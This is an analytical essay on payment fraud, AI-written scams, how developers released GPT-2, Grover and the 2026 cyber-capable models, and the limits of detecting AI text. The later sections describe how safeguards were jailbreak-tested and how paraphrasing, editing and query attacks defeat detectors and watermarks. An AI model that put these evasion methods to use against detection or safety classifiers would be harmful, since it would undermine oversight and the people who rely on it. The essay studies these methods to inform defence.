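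Chips only help at shops with machines that can read them, and shops had little reason to buy those machines while card issuers covered the fraud. The card networks therefore changed who pays. If a criminal uses a counterfeit of a chip card at a shop without a chip reader, the loss now generally falls on the shop's side instead of the issuer's. This gives the party with the weaker security a financial reason to improve it.

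Since a chip can't protect a card number that someone types into a website, the EU added *strong customer authentication*, which requires two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. For remote payments, the code works only for one amount and one payee, so a thief can't reuse it to send a larger sum elsewhere. The rule took full effect for online card payments at the end of 2020.

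Banks can skip this step for some payments, but they must then cover any that turn out to be unauthorised. One exemption lets a bank with a low fraud rate approve remote payments of up to €500 based on its own risk analysis. The bank can offer customers this quicker checkout only while its measured fraud rate stays low.

The rule seems to have worked. In 2021, the value of fraud with online and telephone payments fell by 12%, while total card spending rose by 12%, according to the ECB's *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021*. The pandemic also changed how people shopped and travelled, so authentication may not explain the whole decline. In 2024, card payments within the EEA without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. The card fraud rate was also about 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the rule may not apply, than for domestic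 payments. But these comparisons are between different kinds of payment, so authentication may not account for all of the difference. For bank transfers, the EBA and ECB found higher fraud rates with strong authentication than without it, probably because banks apply it to the riskiest transfers.

### Fraud as a share of card spending

The next table gives fraud as a share of the value of card payments. The European figures come from card networks up to 2021 and from banks and other payment companies after that, so the apparent rise after 2021 may only reflect the change of method.

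| Year | European cards | UK cards |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.048% | – |
| 2016 | – | 0.084% |
| 2019 | 0.036% | 0.084% |
| 2020 | 0.036% | 0.076% |
| 2021 | 0.028% | 0.063% |
| 2022 | 0.026%, then 0.033% (half-years) | 0.060% |
| 2023 | 0.033%, then 0.034% (half-years) | 0.058% |
| 2024 | 0.033% | 0.060% |
| 2025 | – | 0.057% |

The fraud rate of 0.048% in 2008 was the highest the ECB had recorded by 2021. The UK's rate fell by about a third between 2016 and 2025. Over the same period, UK Finance's figures imply that card spending grew by roughly 40%, while annual fraud losses fell slightly, from £618 million to £595 million. By this measure, card-fraud control has more than kept pace. The European rate has improved less since the new series began. It jumped in the second half of 2022 and has since stayed between 0.031% and 0.034%.

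The number of cases has risen, which a fraud rate based on value does not show. UK Finance counted 1.8 million defrauded cards in 2016 and 3.8 million in 2025. The average loss has fallen sharply, and banks refund almost all of these victims, but twice as many cardholders now have to report a fraud and wait for a new card.

### Where the fraud went

The chip's effect on counterfeiting is about as clear as any result in this field. The losses below are in millions of pounds.

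| Type of fraud in the UK | 2016 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 36.9 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Remote purchases with stolen card details | 432.3 | 452.6 | 423.5 |
| Opening or taking over card accounts | 40.0 | 29.7 | 54.0 |
| Payments that victims made themselves | – | 420.7 | 576.4 |

Criminals still make counterfeit cards, but typically use them in countries that have not yet adopted chip cards. Remote purchases now account for most card-fraud losses. In Europe, they made up 28% of card spending in 2024 but 83% of card fraud.

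Strong authentication has pushed criminals towards deceiving customers. UK Finance describes thieves who have a card number and trick its owner into revealing the one-time code, which lets them add the card to a digital wallet on their own phone. In another scheme, a criminal advertises a discounted product on social media. When a customer orders it, the criminal buys it from a real shop with somebody else's card and keeps the customer's money. The customer receives the goods and may never suspect fraud. Even so, the codes have limited the damage, since the average loss on a remote purchase fell from £300 to £132 in a decade.

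The bigger change is in *authorised push payment fraud*, in which the victim sends the money. Software that looks for an intruder has little to detect when the real customer logs in on their usual device and passes every check. UK losses from this fraud rose by 19% in 2025. In Europe, payments made by deceived payers accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. Fraudulent bank transfers totalled €2.5 billion in 2024, nearly twice the value of card fraud. The ECB had warned in its report on 2021 that its success with cards might push fraudsters towards deceiving payers.

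These figures fit the idea that fraud shifts to other methods when one is blocked, but they can't prove it, because nobody tracks whether the same criminals switched. Investment and romance scams might have grown anyway as more of life moved online. Some of the 2025 losses also came from scams that began years earlier, because victims can take a long time to realise they have been defrauded.

Banks have made progress against redirection scams, a kind of authorised fraud in which a criminal impersonates someone the victim means to pay, such as a solicitor, and supplies different account details. Banks can warn the customer that the name doesn't match the account. These scams fell from more than half of authorised losses in 2020 to less than a quarter in 2025. In the other kind of authorised fraud, the victim pays the person they intended to pay, but for an investment or a product that doesn't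 exist. A name check doesn't catch this, and losses from these scams rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million.

Defences may be stronger for cards than for transfers partly because of who bears the losses. Customers bore 38% of card-fraud losses in Europe in 2024, but about 85% of losses from fraudulent transfers, according to EBA (2025). The UK has shifted this balance by requiring banks to reimburse most victims of authorised fraud. Banks had paid back £243 million by the end of 2025, according to *Fraud victims get £243 million back*, from the UK's payments regulator, PSR. PSR also reports less fraud of the types its rule covers, while UK Finance's broader figures show total authorised losses at their highest since 2021. Liability gives banks a reason to act, but they can't easily stop a customer who believes in an investment and ignores the warnings. UK Finance wants social media and telecoms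 companies to share the cost, since 66% of authorised fraud starts online and 17% by phone or text. Its members would benefit, but those companies do see the scam long before the bank does.

### AI-written spam and scams

Language models let criminals write fluent messages in any language and tailor each one to its target. Of the spam defences described above, this directly threatens only the content filter, because block lists, DKIM signatures and sending limits work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message. Better writing may still persuade more recipients. In the earlier example, if a model doubled the share of readers who buy, filters would have to block 99.5% of messages instead of 99% to keep sales level. A tenfold increase would require blocking 99.9%.

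There is little direct evidence on whether spam filters have kept pace. The fraud statistics count money lost, not emails delivered, and sort cases by type of scam without recording whether AI wrote anything. In their foreword to UK Finance's report, the companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin say that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025, and that phishing attempts, which use fake messages to steal passwords or card details, rose by 140%. They also describe criminals using AI to write impersonation scams and deepfakes to open bank accounts. Both companies sell fraud detection, and they don't say how much of the rise AI caused. Phishing has clearly persisted, but more attempts could mean that each one is less likely to succeed.

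UK losses are a partial test of fraud defences against AI, because convincing imitation should help most with scams where criminals pose as a bank, the police or a company's chief executive. Losses to fake bank staff and police fell to £55.5 million in 2025, the lowest since comparable figures began in 2020, and losses to fake chief executives fell to £5.6 million. Some criminals have surely used AI for these scams, but it has not yet overwhelmed the defences against them. One likely reason is that a check on the recipient's name doesn't depend on how well the criminal writes.

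Romance and investment scams, where losses reached record levels, are a greater worry. They can involve weeks of friendly conversation, which a language model could make much cheaper, but no published figure shows how far models contributed to the 2025 increase. Spam filters are poorly suited to catching these scams because they learn from similar messages in many mailboxes, and a conversation written for one person on a social network has no such matches. The average authorised fraud cost its victim about £2,300, so a scammer can profit without sending 12 million messages to find a buyer.

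Defenders can still look for the parts of a scam that a criminal has to reuse, as the 2011 study did with banks. Scammers need accounts to receive the money, and in 2025 British banks disrupted the activity of 12,438 people who lend or run such accounts. Scammers also need to reach victims. When UK Finance shared its intelligence with one large online platform, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts.

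## Release decisions that counted on defenders: GPT-2 in 2019 and the cyber models of 2026

Banks and email providers can adjust their defences every week as criminals change their methods, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. It has to judge beforehand how well other people will cope, as OpenAI had to with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI faced a milder version of this decision with models that find security holes in software. They kept the weights and could still change who had access, but they could not control how fast everyone else fixed the holes.

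### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but did not release the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on eight million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company withheld it because people could use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI published a much smaller version instead. It knew that some researchers could reproduce its results, so it expected withholding the model only to limit how many groups did so at first and to give people more time to discuss the consequences. Some AI researchers considered the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

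In May OpenAI adopted a plan it called staged release, in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each. It hoped that research on bias, detection and misuse would "give us the confidence to publish larger models". It also shared the two largest versions with partners in AI and security, and published hundreds of thousands of text samples from all four versions so other researchers could build detectors.

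| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI published about detection |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | – |
| May | 355 million | Text samples and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | Accuracy in the low to mid-90s; 99.9–99.99% needed |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector that caught about 95% |

The standard OpenAI set in August was for a detector in real use. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 articles. A detector that classified 95% of each kind correctly would catch 95 of the 100 and wrongly flag 495 human-written articles, so 16% of its flags would be right. A detector that classified 99.9% of each kind correctly would catch nearly all of the machine-written articles and wrongly flag about ten others, so 91% of its flags would be right. OpenAI had also found that fine-tuning GPT-2 made its text harder to detect.

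In November OpenAI released the full model along with its best detector. The company judged the detector's accuracy of about 95% too low for it to be used alone, and recommended combining it with metadata, human judgement and public education. OpenAI expected detection to become harder as models grew, and acknowledged that publishing the detector would help people evade it.

OpenAI released the full model when its detector was still far below the standard the company had set three months earlier, so its other reasons for the release must have mattered more. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 they gave the version already public. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. Withholding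 the model was also achieving less over time, because by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models.

Detection research influenced how OpenAI spent the nine months, but a good detector was never a condition of release. OpenAI even described the release as a way "to facilitate detection of outputs of GPT‑2 models", so it hoped better detection would follow. Relying on the 2019 detector for longer would have been a mistake, because it flagged 95% of human passages as AI-written in Jabarian and Imas's 2025 test.

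A staged release also works only while the developer can keep the larger model private. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) contrasts GPT-2 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose developer, Stability AI, first offered it only on hosted servers in 2022. The weights leaked 12 days later.

### Grover and the case for releasing a generator

While OpenAI was holding back GPT-2, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI argued that keeping generators private could leave defenders worse off. Their paper, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), introduced Grover, a model that writes a news article to match a given headline, date and website. People rated propaganda rewritten by Grover as more trustworthy than the human-written originals, with an average score of 2.42 out of 3 compared with 2.19.

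Zellers and colleagues then turned Grover into a detector. They trained it on 5,000 human-written and 5,000 Grover-written articles, and tested it on an equal mixture of the two. Grover classified 92% of the articles correctly, while the best detectors built from other models reached 73%. The researchers concluded that the best defence against Grover was Grover itself, and that releasing generators was "critical".

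Their more detailed results show how much this depends on size.

| Size of Grover detector (parameters) | Text from 124M model | Text from 355M model | Text from 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 90% | 79% | 71% |
| 355 million | 99% | 91% | 80% |
| 1.5 billion | 99.8% | 99% | 92% |

Zellers and colleagues wrote that Grover detects fake news effectively even when the generator is much larger. But the smallest detector misclassified 29% of the articles in the test with the largest generator. That is far from effective, and it seriously weakens their argument because Zellers thought the real danger came from models larger than Grover. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, he estimated that the largest version cost only $35,000 to train and expected a serious propagandist to build something larger. Releasing Grover gave defenders an excellent detector for Grover's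 own text and for GPT-2's, which it detected with 96% accuracy, but a weaker one for text from larger models.

OpenAI's experience also suggests that a detector doesn't have to be built from the generator. It based its detector on RoBERTa, a language model that analyses text rather than writing it, and the detector caught about 95% of the full GPT-2's output. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes OpenAI's findings as partly contrary to those of Zellers and colleagues. A detector needs examples to learn from, but a developer can publish those without the weights, as OpenAI did with the full GPT-2 six months before releasing the model. The weights are more useful for studying fine-tuned versions, which a fixed set of samples can't cover.

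Detection mattered much more in the decision about Grover than in the one about GPT-2, but Zellers also gave two other reasons: such models could not yet do much damage, and others could easily copy them. His team published the smaller versions openly. It shared the largest and most capable version only with research teams that applied and passed vetting, more than 30 in all, to give defenders early access while keeping the model from propagandists.

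### Project Glasswing

Anthropic took a similar approach on a far larger scale in April 2026, giving defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the programme's first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

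On 22 May 2026, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic concluded that the main limit on software security was now how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws.

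Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, and its figures show where a backlog was forming.

| Stage by 22 May 2026 | Flaws of high or critical severity |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
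| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the 530 flaws, some of which they had asked to receive unchecked. If an attacker had obtained an equally capable model that day and found the same flaws, about 455 would still have been unpatched.

Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number. Security researchers usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. There were also too few people to fix the flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up with its reports.

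Companies fixing their own code moved faster. Within three weeks of launching Claude Security, a product that scans software and suggests repairs, Anthropic counted more than 2,100 patches made with its publicly available model Opus 4.7. It attributed the faster pace largely to companies not having to go through volunteers and the disclosure process.

The defenders' head start may have been smaller than the restrictions suggest. In April, Schneier's *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* called the programme a public relations success and noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's discoveries with older, cheaper public models. But he pointed out that finding a flaw is easier than turning it into an attack, and defenders only have to find it. Keeping Mythos private therefore probably delayed attacks more than discovery. Schneier expected the defenders'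 advantage to shrink as stronger models became public.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic also predicted that many other developers would have similar models within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It added about 150 organisations to the project, including water, power and healthcare providers, and planned to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools.

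### What the releases of Fable 5 and Astra rested on

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. A week earlier, it had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* says that Anthropic had made wider access depend on building those safeguards. Classifiers now send risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. An Anthropic manager described the settings as "deliberately more conservative", so they would also divert some legitimate work.

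Anthropic supported this with internal and outside tests. In more than 1,000 hours, testers in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, which is a method that switches off the safeguards for almost any request. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks, so it aimed to make them slow and difficult enough to develop that its staff could catch them before anyone used them widely.

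Anthropic's case for releasing Fable 5 sensibly did not rely on the patches, because patching had barely started. Under the usual 90-day rule, a maintainer who received a report on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing would have had until July to fix the flaw. Glasswing partners also kept their head start after the release, because they received Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards. Their advantage over the public would last as long as Fable's classifiers held and no rival released something comparable. If either condition failed, any unpatched flaws would matter a great deal.

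OpenAI put more emphasis on defenders when it described its plans. On 7 August, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, it wrote in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that such models should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. Three days later it expanded Daybreak, its access programme for approved security workers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers:

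- Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests. OpenAI recommends it for most defenders.
- Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for security research, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can also build working attacks to test a system.

The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. On an OpenAI test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with its normal filters and only 2% with Blue access, because the model itself had also been trained to refuse. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, and was still working with partners to disclose and repair them when it announced the new tiers.

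By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. The safeguards include refusal training, classifiers that screen requests, and monitors that stop the model if it acts without authorisation. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get past the classifiers, but OpenAI gave no comparable figure for them.

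OpenAI called helping defenders "a central pillar of our safety approach", but it did not argue that their repairs had made Astra safe to release. The order of access also suggests that OpenAI was not relying on those repairs. Only a small group of testers would have Astra's advanced cyber abilities at first, and defenders in Daybreak Blue would get them after the launch. OpenAI expected the safeguards to hinder some defensive work in the meantime. Glasswing's partners had the unrestricted model for two months before the public got a restricted one, but most defenders in Daybreak had no such head start with Astra.

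### The patching load of autumn 2026

By autumn, the main limit that Anthropic had identified in May was affecting far more than Glasswing's partners. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a then-record 622 flaws in its July update. In November it fixed more than 1,200, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech outages* (2026). Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos had found.

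Microsoft's numbers are good evidence that a rich software company can fix flaws much faster when it has to. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and publishing one can help attackers find the flaw. Axios reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack for a publicly known Windows flaw. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* cites industry reports that the typical time before attackers exploited a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to about a week in 2025. Meanwhile, the median time organisations took to finish installing patches rose from 32 to 43 days. Those figures predate Mythos, so defenders were already falling behind when the head start began.

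In October researchers disclosed critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs around 70% of websites. The faulty code was more than ten years old, and one researcher using AI had analyzed it in only a week. A cloud provider saw someone try to exploit it on 17 October, four days before the official patch. Some website operators, including European governments, took their sites offline because they doubted they could patch in time.

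Early accounts of the damage differed. The security firm Hunt.io, quoted in a Reuters report in The Indian Express, had seen aggressive attempts by the afternoon of 22 October but no working attack tool among the criminals it tracked. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had anecdotal evidence of successful break-ins. The Costa Rica News, relying on another security firm, describes larger-scale malicious activity soon after the patch. None of these accounts gives a number of victims. The flaws show that six months of privileged access had not been enough to secure some of the most widely used software on the internet.

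Only 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026 (about 1.4%) were known to have been exploited. This supports a calmer view, since organisations can protect themselves by fixing those first. But attackers had had little time to use the flaws disclosed that autumn, and some attacks go unnoticed. The percentage can also fall even if attacks don't, because researchers may report more flaws that nobody would have exploited. The same 1,363 would have been at least 2.7% of the smaller number of flaws disclosed in 2025.

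Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer tool curl, thinks AI tends to find exotic bugs that criminals would struggle to use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), however, concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* that the flaws AI discovers are more likely than others to let an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's computer. Stenberg and Google could both be right, because he was talking about how hard the flaws are to use, and Google's finding concerns what an attacker could do after succeeding.

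### The November outages

In mid-November, a series of failures hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). Many people suspected an attack or a common cause. Mother Jones reports the following explanations.

| Organisation | Official explanation |
|---|---|
| FAA | Too much data from routers in Texas and Arkansas; no underlying cause given |
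| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in its own hardware, unrelated to cybersecurity |
| Microsoft | A problem during an earlier network upgrade, unrelated to cybersecurity or AI |
| NSA | Patching a flaw that researchers had found with heavy use of AI |

Only the NSA's explanation publicly connects an outage to AI. Others suspected that patching had contributed to more outages. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said companies' patching was at times causing "short-term disruption". Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, partly blamed "unintended consequences of patching and configuration changes", according to International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells security testing, said this is plausible because emergency patches change basic components that other software depends on, and companies often install them within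 hours without the usual tests.

The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* separates the failures into routine faults and side effects of patching. It puts the banks' problems in the second group, which conflicts with JPMorgan's account. Cato, a think tank, opposes heavy regulation of AI, but its caution about blaming a single cause fits the official explanations better than theories of a coordinated attack do. If patching did cause some of the outages, slower and more careful repairs would have avoided them but would have left known flaws open for longer.

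The US government had meanwhile reduced its ability to help. Its main civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, had lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, which had also proposed cutting $700 million from the agency's programmes. Small hospitals and volunteer maintainers depend much more on public help than banks, which can hire contractors to handle large numbers of patches.

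Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official and now a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was still optimistic. She told Reuters that AI helps attackers but is a more "valuable friend" to defenders, who can find ten times as many flaws with it. She accepted that patching on this scale would sometimes cause problems. Prince also expected a net benefit, because the flaws had always been there and people were at last removing them. But he thought that for a couple of years "every single week it's going to feel like the sky is falling". In June, Anthropic had estimated that its rivals would need six to 12 months to catch up with Mythos.

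## Why detectors of generated content fall behind

A detector, unlike a software patch, is never finished, because it relies on a difference between human and machine-made content that can shrink with each new model. Theorists have worked out how a shrinking difference limits detection. Their results explain part of the detectors' poor record, but slow updates, the rarity of what they look for and weak incentives probably explain more.

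### The limit for a single text

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit that applies to every possible detector. It depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between human and machine text. TV is the largest gap that any test could achieve between its true positive rate and its false positive rate. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. For any detector:

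AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The formula follows from the definition of TV. The true positive rate can be at most TV higher than the false positive rate, and it can't exceed 100%. AUC is the average true positive rate across all false positive rates, so averaging these maximum values gives the right-hand side.

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
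| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |

The last column matters most to a school. At a TV of 0.5, the best possible detector has a respectable AUC, but it would miss about half of the AI essays if the school tolerates a 1% false positive rate. Catching 90% of them at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

The formula doesn't show how large TV is in practice, and nobody can measure it directly because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV falls as models improve. They found this pattern in an artificial language and in four sizes of GPT-2, where they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared the order in which the groups appeared. But this sorting discards almost everything a detector could use, so the true distance may be much larger than their estimates. GPT-2 also just imitated text from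 the web, whereas developers train today's chatbots to give helpful answers, which often have a recognisable style.

Tests of detectors give better evidence about the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text, because a detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate cannot exceed TV. OpenAI's 2023 classifier caught 26% of AI texts and flagged 9% of human ones, which shows only that TV was at least 0.17 for those texts. In Jabarian and Imas's 2025 test, Pangram missed at most 2.7% of AI passages and flagged no human ones, so TV was probably about 0.97 or more. More than two years of better models had not made unedited chatbot text hard to recognise, so OpenAI's classifier probably failed because it was a poor tool, not because it had reached a mathematical limit.

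The limit is a bigger problem when somebody wants the text to look human. An attacker can train a model to imitate a particular group of writers, or paraphrase its output. Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing cut the true positive rate of OpenAI's 2019 detector from 100% to 60%, at a 1% false positive rate. The AUC of a detector based on predictability fell from 0.965 to 0.252, so it usually rated the paraphrased text as more human than real human writing. Human raters gave 77% of the paraphrases high marks for preserving the content and 89% high marks for grammar and quality. A better detector might still have found a difference, so these results don't prove that the total variation distance (TV) between human and paraphrased text had become small.

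### When more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to judge, such as a suspicious Twitter account that may have hundreds of posts. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, the total variation distance (TV) between human-written and AI-generated collections approaches 1 as the collections grow, even if single posts are nearly impossible to tell apart. The number of posts needed is roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single posts, so if that distance halves, the detector needs about four times as many posts.

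Suppose bots and people differ only in how often their posts contain a certain feature: 55% of bots' posts have it, compared with 45% of people's. The total variation distance (TV) for a single post is then 0.1. The table shows approximately how well a detector could do by counting the posts with that feature.

| Posts from the account | AUC | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
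| 1 | 0.55 | 1% |
| 25 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 38% |
| 400 | 0.998 | 95% |

With 100 posts the AUC looks excellent, but a platform that wanted few false alarms would still miss most of the bots.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested several existing detectors, whose AUC rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as the texts got longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer texts remained easier to classify. In another test, judging passages in pairs instead of singly raised a simple classifier's AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. Doubling the evidence would normally raise it only to about 0.81, so something else in the set-up probably contributed.

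The reply works well for an account with a long history or a website with thousands of articles, but it is much less useful for a single student essay. Sentences in an essay share a topic and a writer, so each one adds less evidence than an independent sample would. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent sentences and found that detection requires more of them. A teacher could examine a whole year's work, but that might only show that the student often uses AI, not whether they used it for a particular essay.

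*Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) points out that some stretches of AI text are indistinguishable from human writing, and proves that detectors then need more sentences to identify the text as AI-generated. If half of the sentences are like this, the average difference per sentence between AI and human text halves, and a detector needs about four times as many sentences.

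Enough editing can make generated text undetectable, however long the text is. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) proves that edits can make a model's output match one possible human source exactly. The amount of editing needed depends on how much more often the model picks any token than the most similar human source would. If the model never picks a token more than 25% more often than that source, replacing about one token in five can be enough. The theorem shows that suitable replacements exist, but an attacker would still have to find them.

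All of these results assume that a text is clearly either human-made or machine-made. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) used language models to rework the opening of Alan Turing's paper on machine intelligence in several ways. A free detector gave the versions very different scores and often rated them as less machine-like than Turing's original. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, distinguishes between judging that a text resembles machine writing, identifying what produced it, and certifying that a particular person wrote it under particular conditions. Detectors judge resemblance, but a university that accuses a student needs something closer to certification.

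### The watermark theorem

A watermark avoids the limit for a single text because the developer makes the model's output different from human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues accept that the total variation distance (TV) between the two can then be close to 1. But the difference has to survive attempts to remove it. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) explains that if a paraphraser brings marked text close to human writing, a detector must either miss much of it or wrongly flag many people's writing.

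Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that no watermark can withstand an attacker who has two abilities:

- The attacker can judge whether an altered answer is still as good a response to the original prompt.
- The attacker can make random changes that have some chance of preserving quality and that, with enough repetition, could turn any good answer into any other.

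Such an attacker can produce an unmarked answer at least as good as the original without knowing the secret key or the watermarking method. The proof relies on the low false positive rate that makes a watermark useful. If the detector rarely flags text its model didn't write, most good answers to a prompt must be unmarked. After enough random changes, the answer no longer depends on the key, so the detector flags it only as often as it would flag unrelated text.

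Text rewritten to remove a watermark has to be as good as the original, but it doesn't have to mean the same thing. A student who wants a B can use any unmarked essay that would earn one, while someone who wants to publish a specific set of claims has less freedom.

Zhang and colleagues' attack lowered the average z-scores of three text watermarks from 3.5–8.2 to 0.7–1.6, too low for reliable detection. GPT-4 rated the original texts only slightly better than the altered ones. Zhang and colleagues expect better AI models to help attackers more than defenders, because attackers can use them to judge and alter text. They assume, but did not prove, that checking an answer is easier than writing one.

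Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, objected that real attackers can neither alter a watermarked text enough to make it independent of the original nor reliably judge its quality. They altered watermarked texts up to 1,000 times and asked language models which of two originals each had come from. The models chose correctly in all 4,555 tests, so the altered texts were still traceable to their originals. The best automated judge of quality also fell well short of human judgement, with an F1 score of 77%. On average, attacks removed the watermark from 26% of texts, or about 10% when counting only those that human reviewers considered at least as good as the original.

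This is good evidence that removing a watermark without any loss of quality is harder than the theorem might suggest. But an altered text can lose its watermark and still have a recognisable topic, so the test with two originals is stricter than an attacker needs. The 10% is an average over seven kinds of alteration, some of which hardly worked. An attacker would choose the best one, which succeeded on 49%, 23% or 18% of texts, depending on the watermark. These rates rely on ten volunteer reviewers, who checked at most 20 texts for each combination.

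How well a detector holds up also depends on how much quality an attacker is willing to lose. Sadasivan and colleagues' paraphrasing reduced detection of a green-list watermark from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a 1% false positive rate. Their raters judged most of the paraphrases good, by a standard that allowed them to be worse than the original and that a spammer would probably accept.

A later paper, *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025), finds a limit on how much damage a watermark can survive, assuming only that each symbol in the output has some independent chance of being corrupted. The result doesn't require the attacker to have either of the two abilities that Zhang and colleagues assume. Zhang and colleagues still recommend watermarks for cases in which people make little effort to remove them, such as keeping AI text out of training data.

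### Practical causes

Most detectors learn from examples, and only the developer of a new generator has examples of its output before release. Sadasivan and colleagues note that trained detectors need further training for each new language model. Without it, detectors fall behind, like the deepfake detectors that did little better than guessing on material from 2024. Continuing to pay for new data can partly fix this problem.

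Attackers can often test their fakes before publishing them, while a detector's makers rarely learn which fakes it missed. *HaloMark* (2026) shows how much access to the detector can matter, using a watermark for embedding vectors, the lists of numbers that search systems use to represent documents. One kind of attack, made without access to the detector, left its AUC above 0.9998. Attackers who could see its exact scores reduced the AUC to 0 in 64 queries. For attackers who saw only yes-or-no answers, 20 queries were enough to make the detector reject 98.6% of the marked vectors, although its AUC was still 0.93. Developers therefore have a reason to limit who can query a watermark's detector, as Anthropic and OpenAI chose to do for the text watermarks they announced in 2026.

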